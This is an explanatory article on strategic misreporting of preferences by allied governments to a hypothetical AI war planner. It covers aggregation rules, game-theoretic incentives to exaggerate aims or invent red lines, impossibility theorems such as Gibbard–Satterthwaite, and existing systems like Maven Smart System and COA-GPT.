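# Strategic misreporting of preferences to an AI war planner that serves several principals

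## What would an AI war planner do with what several governments tell it?

An AI war planner is an AI system that turns stated political aims, limits and resources into a recommended plan for a war or campaign. It could serve a single government, an alliance, or several branches and armed services of one government. In the last two cases, it has to combine several sets of preferences into one plan. The governments, branches or services whose preferences it should serve are its principals.

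No known system combines governments' war aims in this way. Military headquarters use AI software to sort intelligence and draft plans, but allied governments settle their common aims by talking. Using AI for both would raise a problem that economists have long studied outside the military. Once people know that a procedure will turn their statements into a decision, some may do better by misstating what they want. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for procedures under which people do best by being honest. Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one choice. Claims about an AI war planner rest on inference from these theories, from how allies behaved in past wars, and from experiments with AI systems that learn from people who disagree.

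### What each principal reports

NATO's present procedure gives an idea of what the planner would need to know. In a crisis, as NATO describes it, the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat, first orders an assessment and then issues political guidance. The alliance's top commander turns the guidance into a concept of operations and then into an operations plan. The member states' military chiefs endorse the plan, the Council approves it, and forces deploy only after the Council gives a further authorisation. Nobody votes at any stage, and according to NATO, talks continue until a decision is acceptable to all. The commander therefore receives one agreed text after the governments have done their trading, and they never have to write down how much each aim was worth to them.

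An AI war planner that did the combining itself would need that in writing. A principal's report, meaning what it tells the planner, has four parts:

- its aims, such as driving an invader out of a province or keeping a strait open;
- the importance of each aim, which is to say how much of one it would give up to get more of another;
- its red lines, the limits that it says no acceptable plan may cross;
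- the forces it offers, including bases and supplies.

Most of this has a counterpart in NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which covers objectives, political constraints, the resources nations provide, and caveats (national restrictions on what a country's troops may do in a multinational operation). Importance is the part that governments can leave unstated when they decide by consensus, and it is also the hardest to check. An inspector can count the tanks in a brigade, and a lawyer can look up whether a country's constitution forbids a deployment, but nobody can look up how much a cabinet dreads losing two hundred soldiers.

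### Five ways to make one plan out of many reports

The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns all the reports into one plan. Suppose an alliance is about to push an invader back over a border and must decide how far beyond the border its troops should go. Five simple rules could each turn the members' reports into a decision.

1. The average. Each principal names the depth it prefers, and the planner takes the mean.
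2. The median. The planner puts the same numbers in order and takes the middle one. If three governments name 0, 20 and 70 kilometres, the median is 20 and the average 30.
3. The weighted sum of scores. Each principal has a score for every candidate plan. The planner multiplies each score by that principal's weight, adds up the results and recommends the plan with the highest total. In symbols, it picks the plan x that makes w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) largest, where uᵢ(x) is principal i's score for the plan and wᵢ is its weight.
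4. The best plan within all red lines. The planner strikes out every plan that crosses anybody's red line and chooses among the rest by some other rule, for instance a weighted sum.
5. The best plan for the worst-off principal. For each plan the planner finds the lowest score that any principal gives it, then picks the plan whose lowest score is highest. Economists call this maximin.

The average and the median need options that lie along a line, and whole campaigns rarely do, because plans differ at once in route, targets, timing and whose troops go first. Scores can still be used to compare such plans. No government would score thousands of plans by hand, so the planner would presumably calculate the scores from each government's report. It would multiply how far a plan achieves each aim by the importance the government gave that aim, then add up the results. A weighted sum of these scores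 therefore contains two sets of weights. Each government reports its own importance weights, but the alliance has to negotiate the weights wᵢ, which could be equal or follow, say, the number of troops each country sends.

The planner also needs a common scale to add one government's scores to another's, or to judge which government is worse off, as maximin requires. There is no natural scale for this. A usual fix is to rescale each government's scores so that its worst plan gets 0 and its best gets 100, but this treats a government with little at stake exactly like one fighting for its survival.

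A red line rules out a plan no matter how highly the other principals score it, whereas under a weighted sum, their high scores can outweigh one principal's very low score. If the red lines together rule out every plan, the principals get the disagreement outcome, which is whatever happens without a joint plan. For example, each might fight alone, or nobody might fight. NATO's consensus rule is close to this, since any one government can hold up a plan. But governments can persuade each other to drop an objection, and a calculation has no step for that unless its designers add one.

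A planner might also have no written rule for weighing the governments' wishes. If a staff officer pasted the statements of NATO's 32 governments into a large language model (an AI that produces text in answer to text) and asked for a plan, the model would produce one by trading those wishes against one another in a way nobody could identify.

### Misreports and their lookalikes

A misreport is a report that differs from the principal's real preferences and is meant to change the plan. Several kinds of awkward report meet only one of these conditions, so they are not misreports.

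A government that objects to a plan can be disagreeing honestly. In February 2003 the United States asked NATO to start planning for Turkey's defence in case Iraq attacked it during the coming war. France, Germany and Belgium objected. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), they argued that agreeing would concede that Iraq had obstructed the UN's weapons inspectors, which they considered unproven, and would serve as a pretext for war. NATO's Secretary General then invoked the "silence procedure", under which a government that objects must send him a formal letter, and all three sent one. An outsider cannot rule out that they had further reasons. But if they gave their real view in the letters, they were not misreporting, even though their objection was inconvenient for the United States.

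A government that changes its mind is not misreporting either. If it accepts bombing in March and rules it out in May, after a stray missile has killed civilians, both reports are truthful. A cabinet that has not decided whether it wants the enemy's leadership gone has no settled preference to misreport, and it may discover what it wants only when it sees a draft plan. Sometimes an official enters the wrong limit, or the planner misreads a vague sentence. The report or the planner's reading of it is then wrong, but nobody intended the error.

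Misreports come in two forms. One is exaggeration, in which a principal overstates how much it wants or opposes something. For example, a government might dislike sending its pilots against the air defences around the enemy's capital but be willing to send them if the campaign depended on it. It tells the planner that any such mission crosses a red line, so the planner gives the mission to another ally's pilots.

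Concealment means leaving out an aim, a reservation or a willingness to compromise. For example, a second government might hope to keep an enemy port after the war. It argues for an advance along the coast on the grounds that ships can supply the troops there, and does not mention the port's future. Every sentence in its report may be true, leaving no false statement for anyone to disprove. The first government's false red line could at least come to light if its pilots later flew the mission.

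### What the systems of 2026 take in

Maven Smart System NATO, made by the American company Palantir, is the AI platform of NATO's operational command. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase in March 2025, six months after outlining the requirements. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the system's uses are intelligence fusion, targeting, battlefield awareness, planning and faster decisions.

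Accounts of the Maven Smart System's readiness differ by one word. Rozouvan, in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, wrote that the system had reached "full operational capability", and other outlets used the same phrase. NATO's own statement, in NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), adds the word "technical", which seems to narrow the claim. It dates the milestone to 22 June 2026, and NATO's military headquarters announced it on 30 June. NCIA confirmed in a letter that the software met the command's requirements, and NATO's security board cleared it for the classified network, so headquarters are allowed to use it in real operations. It is less clear how much they have learned to do with it. In March, Vice Admiral James Morley of NATO's command in Norfolk told Janes that "we are at the foothills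 of understanding what it can do for us".

Maven's inputs are mostly information about the battlefield. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, who heads AI for NATO's Maven team, said in AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that Maven combines data from the alliance's targeting system, its intelligence software and its operations centre. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, relaying a report in The Times, listed drone video, satellite images, radar data and intercepted communications as inputs. It added that Maven estimates which NATO forces are nearest, how long a strike would take and how much fuel it would need, then suggests courses of action to commanders.

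Governments already set limits inside the system. Lubecke explained that if a nation supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, a tag in the image's data can keep it out of the targeting workflow. This is the closest thing to a red line that NATO's software is known to enforce automatically. But the tag governs only that image, and does not record what the nation wants from a war or what it would trade away.

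COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army Research Laboratory, is closer to a full planner because it drafts courses of action, which are outline plans that give each unit a task. As described in *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), the commander's staff supply the mission objective, a description of the terrain, and lists of friendly and enemy units with their positions. A language model, at that time OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, combines these with excerpts from military doctrine and returns several plans within seconds. The commander picks one and corrects it in ordinary words, for example by telling the system to send both aviation units against the enemy's aircraft.

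The researchers tested COA-GPT's plans in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where the task was to attack across a river with four bridges. A plan earned ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for each friendly unit lost or driven back across. In 50 simulated battles per version of the system, the text-only version outscored earlier AI methods on average, even without human corrections. The best version with corrections scored within 3.4 percent of a human expert, though friendly losses were higher with COA-GPT's plans than with the other methods.

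The scoring rests on a political judgement that losing one friendly unit cancels out destroying one enemy unit. A researcher can set that exchange rate for a single army in a game, but allied governments would disagree about the rate and about whether a lost unit counts the same regardless of who sent it. A planner that served them all would have to rely on their reports to settle both questions.

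The Army tried COA-GPT again at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026, during its largest experimental exercise. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the programme's manager, Amar Marathe, said that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team of soldiers and systems is a major scientific hurdle. His group is addressing it by letting leaders at several levels draw on a shared map. So even inside one army, a planner can get people's wishes wrong when nobody has misstated them.

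Neither Maven nor COA-GPT is reported to combine several governments' war aims. Related projects also work for one country at a time. Thunderforge is meant to draft and wargame operations plans for American commands in the Pacific and Europe (DefenseScoop, 2025), and Poland has signed a contract for its own Maven (Adamowski, 2026).

### When it is fair to assume that everyone is on one team

COA-GPT's design assumes that the commander means what he types. Much defence research makes a similar assumption about groups, treating everyone who reports to a central planner as a member of one team who states preferences truthfully, so the planner only has to combine them well. The danger it considers is that an enemy or chance has distorted what loyal members believe. NATO doctrine likewise calls for planning based on "a culture of mutual respect, trust, transparency and understanding".

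This assumption is often sound. The intelligence, engineer and artillery officers on one commander's staff win or lose together, much of what they report is fact that a colleague can check, and the commander can dismiss anyone who lies. The assumption may also hold for allies if an attack threatens all of them about equally and only one response makes sense. Familiarity also helps. NATO says its members consult so regularly that they often know each other's positions in advance. An invented red line would surprise people who have heard the real position for years.

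The assumption is weaker when the plan distributes burdens and rewards among the allies, for example by determining whose brigade crosses the river first, whose ports the enemy's missiles will hit, and who gets a say in the peace. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that allies facing a common threat still have their own priorities, because their leaders answer to constituencies at home, and that these priorities sometimes conflict with the alliance's goals. The article also warns that AI may speed up war until leaders have too little time for the negotiation and compromise that alliances depend on. More would then depend on what each government had reported beforehand, and less on talks in which its allies could have questioned that report.

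## When does it pay to misstate an aim or a red line?

Whether an ally gains by misstating an aim or a red line depends largely on the aggregation rule. Suppose allies A, B and C are planning a campaign and need only agree on its intensity, on a scale from 0 (purely defensive) to 100 (everything the alliance has). A wants 20, B wants 60 and C wants 90. Each ally loses one point for every unit between the plan and its ideal, so with a plan at 50, A would lose 30 points, B 10 and C 40.

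### Aims under an average

Suppose the planner averages the three reports. If all are honest, the plan comes out at 56.7, and A loses 36.7 points, B 3.3 and C 33.3. If A reports 0 instead of 20 while the others stay honest, the average drops to 50 and A loses only 30. C has the same reason to report 100 instead of 90. Once both have done so, the average is 53.3, which is too low for B, so B reports 80 and brings it to 60.

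At that point no ally gains by changing its report while the other two keep theirs, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. A wants a lower average but cannot report less than 0, C wants a higher one but already reports the maximum of 100, and B has exactly the plan it wants. Even B, the moderate ally, misreports by 20 units, as much as A and twice as much as C. It exaggerates because the other two reports average 50 and its own counts for only a third, not because it wants an extreme campaign.

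A now loses 40 points, more than if everyone had been honest, but if it alone went back to reporting 20, the average would rise to 66.7 and A would lose 46.7. B and C are each 3.3 points better off than under honest reporting, so the three allies' total loss falls from 73.3 to 70. In this example exaggeration harms the planner's information more than the plan, because anyone who took the reports at face value would conclude that two of the three allies wanted something close to all-out war.

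The pattern is general. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved that averaging has only one equilibrium outcome whenever preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each participant has one ideal point and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Their formula takes the median of the allies' ideals and the averages that would result if one ally, or two, reported 100 and the rest 0. Here those numbers are 20, 33.3, 60, 66.7 and 90, so the outcome is 60. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, showed that if all the ideals differ, at most one participant reports anything other than 0 or 100 in equilibrium, and that participant gets exactly what it wants. B is that participant here because its ideal lies between 33.3 and 66.7. If B wanted 75, it would report 100 and still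 get only 66.7.

People do behave roughly like this. In an experiment reported in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects by averaging their proposals. The experimenters assigned each player an ideal division and paid the player more the closer the result came to it. Excluding cases where theory predicted honesty, only about 6 percent of proposals were honest. Players who knew nothing about the others' ideals learned from the result of each round, which was all they saw, and were honest 21 percent of the time in the first round and 2 percent in the fifth.

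If an AI war planner circulated draft plans and invited revisions, its principals could learn to misreport in the same way, without needing to know what the others really wanted. Starting from honest reports, A would change its report to 0, B to 90 and C to 100, and then B would lower its report to 80 and stop.

Dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging, as figure skating does with judges' scores, mostly fails to prevent exaggeration, according to *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019). In a group of five, two participants may report each extreme, so dropping one report from each end still leaves one at each extreme. In theory, everyone but possibly one participant still reports an extreme unless the rule drops all but the middle report. In the laboratory, trimming made people only slightly more honest.

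### Red lines and a game of chicken

Now suppose everyone already knows the three ideals, so the average stays at 56.7 and an ally can lie only about its red line. The planner moves the average to the nearest point that all the red lines permit. If no such point exists, there is no joint plan (the disagreement outcome), and each ally loses 60 points. A would therefore actually accept anything up to 80, and C anything down to 30. But A can claim that it will accept nothing above 40, and C that it will accept nothing below 70.

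| | C makes no claim | C claims "nothing below 70" |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no claim | Plan at 56.7: A loses 36.7, C loses 33.3 | Plan at 70: A loses 50, C loses 20 |
| A claims "nothing above 40" | Plan at 40: A loses 20, C loses 50 | No plan: A loses 60, C loses 60 |

If C makes no claim, A does better to make one, losing 20 points instead of 36.7. If C makes a claim, A does better to keep quiet, losing 50 points instead of 60. The same holds with the roles reversed. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

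The game has two equilibria in which exactly one ally claims a false red line and the other gives way. Each ally prefers the equilibrium in which it makes the claim, so moving first is an advantage. If A announces its red line first and C believes A will not withdraw it, C does best to make no claim.

When A and C report at the same time, neither knows whether the other will insist. This creates a third equilibrium, in which A claims with probability p and C claims with probability q. A expects to lose 20(1 − q) + 60q if it claims and 36.7(1 − q) + 50q if it does not. A is willing to randomize only when these losses are equal, which happens when q is 0.625. Likewise, C is willing to randomize only when 20(1 − p) + 60p equals 33.3(1 − p) + 50p, so p is about 0.57. Both claim with probability 0.57 × 0.625, so planning fails about 36 percent of the time, even though all three allies would have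 preferred any plan between 30 and 80 to failure. On average A loses 45 points and C about 43, which is worse for both than if neither could invent a red line.

The 36 percent figure shows that allies can wreck a plan that each of them wants without anyone being irrational, because each is right to think that the other might give way. It is not a forecast, since governments don't choose their red lines at random.

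### Hiding approval of a compromise

When the planner compares plans by a weighted sum of the allies' scores, an ally can shift the result by hiding that it would accept a compromise. For example, suppose the planner must choose among a limited, a medium and a wide campaign, and three allies with equal weight each score every plan from 0 to 10.

| | Limited | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's honest scores | 10 | 6 | 0 |
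| B's honest scores | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| C's honest scores | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Total if all are honest | 14 | **20** | 15 |
| Total if C scores the medium plan 0 | 14 | 13 | **15** |
| Total if A then scores the medium plan 10 | 14 | **17** | 15 |

If everyone is honest, the medium plan wins, and C values it at 7. If C pretends that the medium plan is worthless, the wide plan wins instead, which C values at 10 and A likes least. A can bring back the medium plan by overrating it, and any score above 8 is enough. C cannot respond, because it already gives the medium plan the lowest possible score and the wide plan the highest. The alliance ends up with the plan that honesty would have produced, but the reported scores now show A valuing the medium plan as much as its favourite and C giving it no value.

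C's move is risky if C does not know the others' scores. If B had given the wide plan 3 points instead of 5, the move would have produced the limited plan, which C values at 0. C would gain 3 points if the move works and lose 7 if it fails this way, so C should try it only if it is more than 70 percent sure of success.

In a laboratory version of this dilemma, most people played safe. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, had students in committees of three give 4, 3, 2 and 1 points to four options. One member knew the others' preferences and could get their own favourite by marking down their second choice, which would otherwise have won. Informed members who voted at the same time as the others tried this only 11 to 17 percent of the time. Nearly half did the reverse and gave their second choice the most points, mainly to make sure they avoided something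 worse. When informed members could see the actual votes first, they manipulated successfully in about 50 percent of the cases where it was possible.

A participant can also gain by claiming to prefer one of two options it likes equally. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (2026) gives an example in which three members rank three proposals and the top two go to a final round. One member likes proposals a and b equally and c least. If it reports this honestly, b and c go through. If it claims to prefer a to b, a and b go through and c is eliminated.

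Adding up scores is especially vulnerable to such tactics. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2013) simulated elections under eight voting rules and found that range voting, in which voters score each candidate and the highest total wins, was among the most vulnerable. The simulations covered elections, not alliances, but an alliance has everything C's trick requires.

### What decides the size of the gain

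A government with less influence over the plan has less to gain from lying, but if lying has no downside, it has to exaggerate more to get the same effect. In an average of 32 equally weighted governments, A could move the plan by only about 0.6 points by reporting 0 instead of 20. Li and colleagues found that when participants do not know each other's ideals, each one that is not already at an end of the scale exaggerates by a factor of one divided by its weight. If B had half the total weight and A and C a quarter each, B would need to report only 70 to get its 60.

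The effect of a red line, unlike that of a stated aim, does not depend on the government's weight. If the average would otherwise be 56.7, A's false claim of "nothing above 40" lowers the plan by 16.7 points, whether A has a third of the weight or a thirty-second. A small ally would therefore gain far more by inventing a limit than by exaggerating an aim. If an AI war planner treated every red line as absolute, smaller governments would probably report many of them.

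How much a false red line can achieve depends on the disagreement outcome. If each ally lost 100 points without a plan, instead of 60, A would make its claim with probability 0.21 and C with 0.25, and planning would fail only about 5 percent of the time. If A lost just 45 points without a plan and C still lost 60, A would always make its claim, because it would lose 50 by giving way. C, knowing this, would make no claim and accept a plan at 40. The ally that can best manage without the others has the strongest bargaining position, so allies also have a reason to overstate how well they could manage alone. But A could not push the plan down to 20, because C would lose 70 points and would rather have no plan.

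The scale limits how far anyone can exaggerate. If it ran from 0 to 200, C would report 200, A and B would both report 0, and the plan would be 66.7, which B could not bring any lower. If it ran from 20 to 90, A and C would report their true ideals, but only because those are the ends of the scale. B would report 70, and the plan would stay at 60.

With scores, the ceiling of 10 stops A from giving the limited plan 1,000 points. Rescaling every ally's scores to run from 0 to 10 would set the same ceiling for everyone. It would also defeat C's trick in this example. B's scores would become 0 for the limited plan, 10 for the medium plan and 3.3 for the wide plan, so the medium plan would beat the wide one by 16 to 13.3 even if C gave the medium plan 0. But rescaling would not change C's false scores, which already run from 0 to 10. If B's rescaled score for the wide plan were 8, the trick would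 work again.

Knowing the other reports matters much less when the planner averages ideals than when it adds up scores. With an average, an ally needs only a rough idea of whether the result will fall above or below its ideal. Suppose A, B and C were equal allies who knew nothing about each other and thought every ideal from 0 to 100 equally likely. The formula in Li and colleagues gives reports of 0, 80 and 100, the same as with full knowledge. (The formula assumes that losses grow with the square of the distance, but in this symmetrical case a loss of one point per unit leads to the same reports.) With 32 equal members, about 97 percent of possible ideals would lead to a report at one end of the scale. To bury a compromise under scoring, however, an ally has to know how close the totals are. This probably explains much of why students exaggerated readily in one experiment and cautiously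 in the other.

Governments have staff to do these calculations, and far more at stake than a few euros. But even allies who know each other's positions well would seldom see each other's reports before submitting their own, unless the planner's designers allowed it.

### Where exaggeration does not pay

If all three allies wanted an intensity of 60, honest reports would give them that, and none could gain by misreporting. A misreport also gains nothing when the margin is too large to overturn. If B had scored the medium plan 10, that plan would have beaten the wide plan by 16 to 15 even after C's misreport.

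Exaggeration can also backfire. Suppose B and C report honestly, and A copies C's tactic by scoring the medium plan 0 to help the limited one. The medium plan falls to 14 points, level with the limited plan, and the wide plan wins with 15. A ends up with a plan it values at 0 instead of a compromise it values at 6.

So far, lying has carried no penalty. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that whether people manipulate when they can depends partly on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the result. A government that dislikes lying to its allies, fears being found out or has to pay for each red line may decide that a gain of 0.6 points does not justify lying. Under some rules, there is also nothing to gain. If the planner took the median of the three reports instead of the average, A could report 0 and C could report 100, and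 the plan would still be at B's 60.

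## Can any rule for combining preferences make honesty the best policy?

Economists call a rule strategyproof if no principal can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Taking the median of the reported numbers is strategyproof, but decisions about a war seldom come down to one number. When principals choose among three or more plans and may rank them in any order, a theorem from the 1970s shows that the only strategyproof rule that does not use chance is to let a single principal decide. Every way around the theorem gives up one of its conditions, and each has a drawback in war planning.

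### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Two people proved the theorem independently: the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite two years later. It applies to any procedure that meets these conditions:

- at least three options can win;
- each participant may submit any ranking of the options;
- the rankings alone determine a single winner, with no element of chance.

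Under such a procedure, either one participant is a dictator, who always gets its favourite among the options that can win, or in at least one situation a participant can get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard (1977) notes in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* that this holds whether or not participants may rank two options as equal.

The original proofs relied on Arrow's impossibility theorem. A later proof by Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg is easier to follow. Suppose two allies, A and B, report their preferences over three plans (limited, medium and wide) to a strategyproof rule that can select any of the three. B's menu is the list of plans that B could bring about by varying its own report while A's report stays fixed.

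1. B always gets its favourite plan on the menu. Otherwise it could get that plan by misreporting.
2. A's favourite is always on B's menu. Say A's favourite is the limited plan. Some pair of reports produces that plan, since it can win. If B submits its report from that pair, A is able to get the limited plan, so A's honest report must also get it, or A would have a reason to lie. B therefore has a report that leads to the limited plan when A is honest.
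3. The menu depends only on which plan A puts first. Suppose two of A's possible reports both put the limited plan first, but the wide plan is on B's menu after one of them and missing after the other. If B likes the wide plan best and the limited plan second, it gets the wide plan in one case and the limited plan in the other. An ally A whose honest report led to the wide plan would then submit the other report and get its favourite.
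4. The menu contains either A's favourite alone or all three plans. Suppose A puts the limited plan first and the menu is limited and medium. Let A rank the plans limited, wide, medium, and let B rank them wide, medium, limited. B gets the medium plan, which A likes least. If A claimed that the wide plan was its favourite, that plan would be on the menu, B would take it, and A would have its second choice.
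5. The menu cannot be short for one favourite and full for another. Suppose it holds only the limited plan when A puts that plan first, but all three when A puts the medium plan first. Let A rank the plans medium, limited, wide, and let B like the wide plan best. An honest A gets the wide plan. By claiming to like the limited plan best, it would get that instead.

A is the dictator if the menu always contains only A's favourite plan, and B is the dictator if it always contains all three plans. Induction on the number of allies extends the result to larger groups.

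Asking for scores instead of rankings does not help. Gibbard's 1973 paper covers any procedure in which participants' actions lead to a definite outcome, whether they fill in score sheets, write letters or answer questions over several rounds. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some participant with some set of preferences has no course of action that is best whatever the others do. C was in this position earlier, since giving the medium plan a false 0 could help or hurt C depending on B's scores. The theorem applies however the planner calculates the plan, so a more capable planner has the same problem if the reports are its only information.

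The range of strategyproof rules is slightly wider if rules can use chance. In 1977 Gibbard studied rules that turn rankings into a probability for each option, and proved that every strategyproof one amounts to a lottery over procedures in which either only one participant's ballot counts or only two fixed options can win.

### Two options, or one ally that decides

With only two options, voting by simple majority, two thirds or unanimity is strategyproof, because voting for an option can only help it. So an alliance that must either adopt one finished plan or do nothing can, in theory, expect honest votes, since a government that preferred the plan to nothing would only hurt itself by blocking it. In practice, though, a government may block a plan because it hopes for a revised one, which is a third option, so the two-option result no longer applies.

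Somebody also has to pick the two options. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 10, the medium plan beats each of the others by two votes to one. But the wide plan beats the limited one by the same margin, so C would get the wide plan, its favourite, if it could keep the medium plan off the ballot. If the allies' reports decided which two plans reached the ballot, the procedure as a whole would again have three possible outcomes, and the theorem would apply.

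In an alliance, a dictator would be a lead nation whose preferences alone determine the plan. It gets what it asks for, and the other allies cannot change the plan by lying. Gibbard describes a milder version, a serial dictatorship, in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the plans that the dictator likes equally well. For example, a lead nation that cared only about retaking a province might not mind which of two ports supplied its troops, so the next ally could choose the port.

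Allies can leave, which makes it hard for a lead nation to remain a dictator in the theorem's sense. If it changes the plan to stop another country from taking its brigades home, that country's wishes affect the outcome. The lead nation is then no longer a dictator, and the other country has a reason to exaggerate how readily it would leave. A lead nation that ignored everyone else's wishes would give them no reason to lie, but it might have few allies.

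### Drawing a principal by lot

Gibbard gives some deliberately unattractive examples of rules that use chance to make honesty the best policy. One is to put every ballot in a hat, draw one and adopt the favourite option on it. For an alliance, this means choosing a dictator at random. Each ally does best to name its real favourite, because its ballot matters only if the planner draws it, in which case the planner adopts the option it names.

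With the same scores as before, A would name the limited plan, B the medium one and C the wide one, so each plan would have one chance in three. A and B would average 5.3 points and C 5.7. The medium plan would give A 6 points for certain and B and C 7 each, so all three would prefer it to the draw. If the draw produced the limited or the wide plan, two of the three would want to switch to the medium plan, and it is hard to imagine their parliaments sending soldiers to fight for a plan chosen by lottery.

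This waste is hard to avoid. Gibbard proved that the only strategyproof procedures that never choose an option everyone ranks below another are lotteries over dictators. If the procedure must also never produce a lottery that all participants would exchange for another, only an ordinary dictatorship remains.

Another of Gibbard's examples is to draw two options at random and let the participants vote between them. This does better here, because the medium plan wins in two of the three possible pairs. But if a planner had generated a thousand candidate plans, each would have a 1 in 500 chance of reaching the ballot, and the allies might well be voting on two bad ones.

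### The median on a single scale

Choosing the median makes honesty the best policy when the allies need to settle only one number and their preferences are single-peaked. Suppose again that A, B and C want campaign intensities of 20, 60 and 90. The median is 60, so A loses 40 points, B loses nothing and C loses 30.

B already has the figure it wants, 60. A would like a lower figure, but any report from 0 to 60 leaves 60 in the middle, and a higher report would raise the figure. If A reported 75, the three numbers would be 60, 75 and 90, and the plan would move up to 75. C would like a higher figure, but any report from 60 to 100 leaves the plan at 60, and a report of 50 would lower it to 50.

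Other numbers would give the same result. If misreporting moves the median at all, it can only move it further from the ally's own ideal. An ally can therefore see that honesty is its best policy without knowing what the others want, or how strongly.

This does not contradict the theorem, because allies with single-peaked preferences cannot hold every possible ranking. Step 4 of the proof required A to rank the limited plan first, the wide plan second and the medium plan last. No ally whose preferences are single-peaked on a scale of intensity can have that ranking.

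The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family of strategyproof rules. An alliance can add fixed ballots to the real ones and take the median of the combined set. If three allies ask for 20, 60 and 90 and the alliance adds two ballots at 0, the median is 20, so the most cautious ally sets the intensity. If it instead adds one ballot at 0 and one at 100, the result is the ordinary median, 60. Dietrich and List note that always taking the lowest number, the highest, or any other fixed place in the order is as safe from manipulation as taking the middle.

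With an even number of members, such as NATO's 32, two of the reported numbers are in the middle. The alliance would have to decide in advance to use, say, the lower one. If it averaged the two, the governments in the middle could again gain by exaggerating.

The protection disappears if a government's preferences have two peaks. A government might want a full-scale campaign or, failing that, none at all, and regard anything in between as worse than either. If the other two allies report 0 and 50, its honest report of 100 makes the median 50, but a false report of 0 makes the median 0, which it prefers. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that rejecting ballots that are not single-peaked would not solve this, since it would just force people with other preferences to misreport them.

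Using the median also doesn't stop members from inventing red lines. If the planner moved the median to the nearest point that every red line allowed, A could still claim that it would accept nothing above 40 and get 40 instead of 60. An alliance could remove this incentive by using the lowest report, which would let each member limit the intensity without red lines. But then the alliance would fight at an intensity of 20, no matter how much more B and C wanted.

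### When one plan settles several questions

If a plan must settle several questions, the planner could take a separate median for each. This remains strategyproof if what each ally wants on one question does not depend on the answer to another, but in a military plan it usually does.

Suppose the allies must decide how far to advance and how many brigades to send. A wants 20 kilometres and 2 brigades, B wants 60 kilometres and 3 brigades, and C wants 90 kilometres and 9 brigades. Taking the median of each gives a plan of 60 kilometres and 3 brigades. But A wanted only 2 brigades because it wanted a short advance. If the troops are going 60 kilometres, A thinks they need 6 brigades to avoid being cut off. By reporting 6 instead of 2, A raises the median to 6 and gets a plan it likes better.

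The planner could let the allies settle the distance first and the brigades afterwards. A could then be honest about the brigades, but the allies would choose their reports on distance partly for their effect on the number of brigades. Border and Jordan proved that no procedure solves this problem in general, at least for participants whose losses grow with the square of the gap between the plan and their ideal. If participants' preferences on different questions may be linked, even very weakly, every strategyproof rule that adopts a plan when all participants name it as their ideal is a dictatorship.

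Separate medians can also produce a plan that makes no sense. Suppose the three governments report how fast the troops should advance, for how many days, and how far.

| | Kilometres a day | Days | Total distance (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| Median | 5 | 9 | 60 |

Each government's figures are consistent, but the combined figures are not, because troops who advance 5 kilometres a day for 9 days cover 45 kilometres, not 60. Dietrich and List give a similar example in which three experts estimate a country's productivity, employment and total output. The median estimates of productivity and employment imply an output of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of output is 2,900 billion.

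The planner could ignore the reports on distance and calculate the distance from the other two medians. But if B cared mainly about reaching 60 kilometres, it could then claim to want about 6.7 kilometres a day. That would become the median speed, and 9 days at that speed come to 60 kilometres.

Dietrich and List proved that whenever constraints tie three or more questions together, no rule that is safe from manipulation can do all of the following: accept every consistent set of answers, always return a consistent result, treat all participants alike, and favour neither side in advance when the group splits between two sets of answers. An operations plan has many such constraints, since fuel, distance, speed, troop numbers and time all limit one another.

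### Making allies pay for their influence

Payments are another way to keep reports honest. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973, chooses the plan with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays for the harm its report did to the others, which is the value they would have got without that report minus the value they get from the chosen plan.

Suppose the alliance must choose between a limited and a wide plan. Compared with the limited plan, the wide one is worth −30 to A, +10 to B and +35 to C, in some currency that all three value equally. The total is +15, so the planner chooses the wide plan.

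| | Value of the wide plan | Total for the other two | Payment | Result after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30 | +45 | 0 | −30 |
| B | +10 | +5 | 0 | +10 |
| C | +35 | −20 | 20 | +15 |
| All three | +15 | | 20 | −5 |

The wide plan would still have won without A's report or without B's, so neither pays. Without C's report, the limited plan would have won, and A and B would together have been 20 better off. C therefore pays 20.

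C cannot lower its payment by lying, because the amount depends only on what A and B report. If C claimed 100, it would still pay 20, and if it claimed 15, the limited plan would win and C would miss out on a gain of 15. A could stop the wide plan by claiming −50, but it would then pay 45 to avoid a loss of 30.

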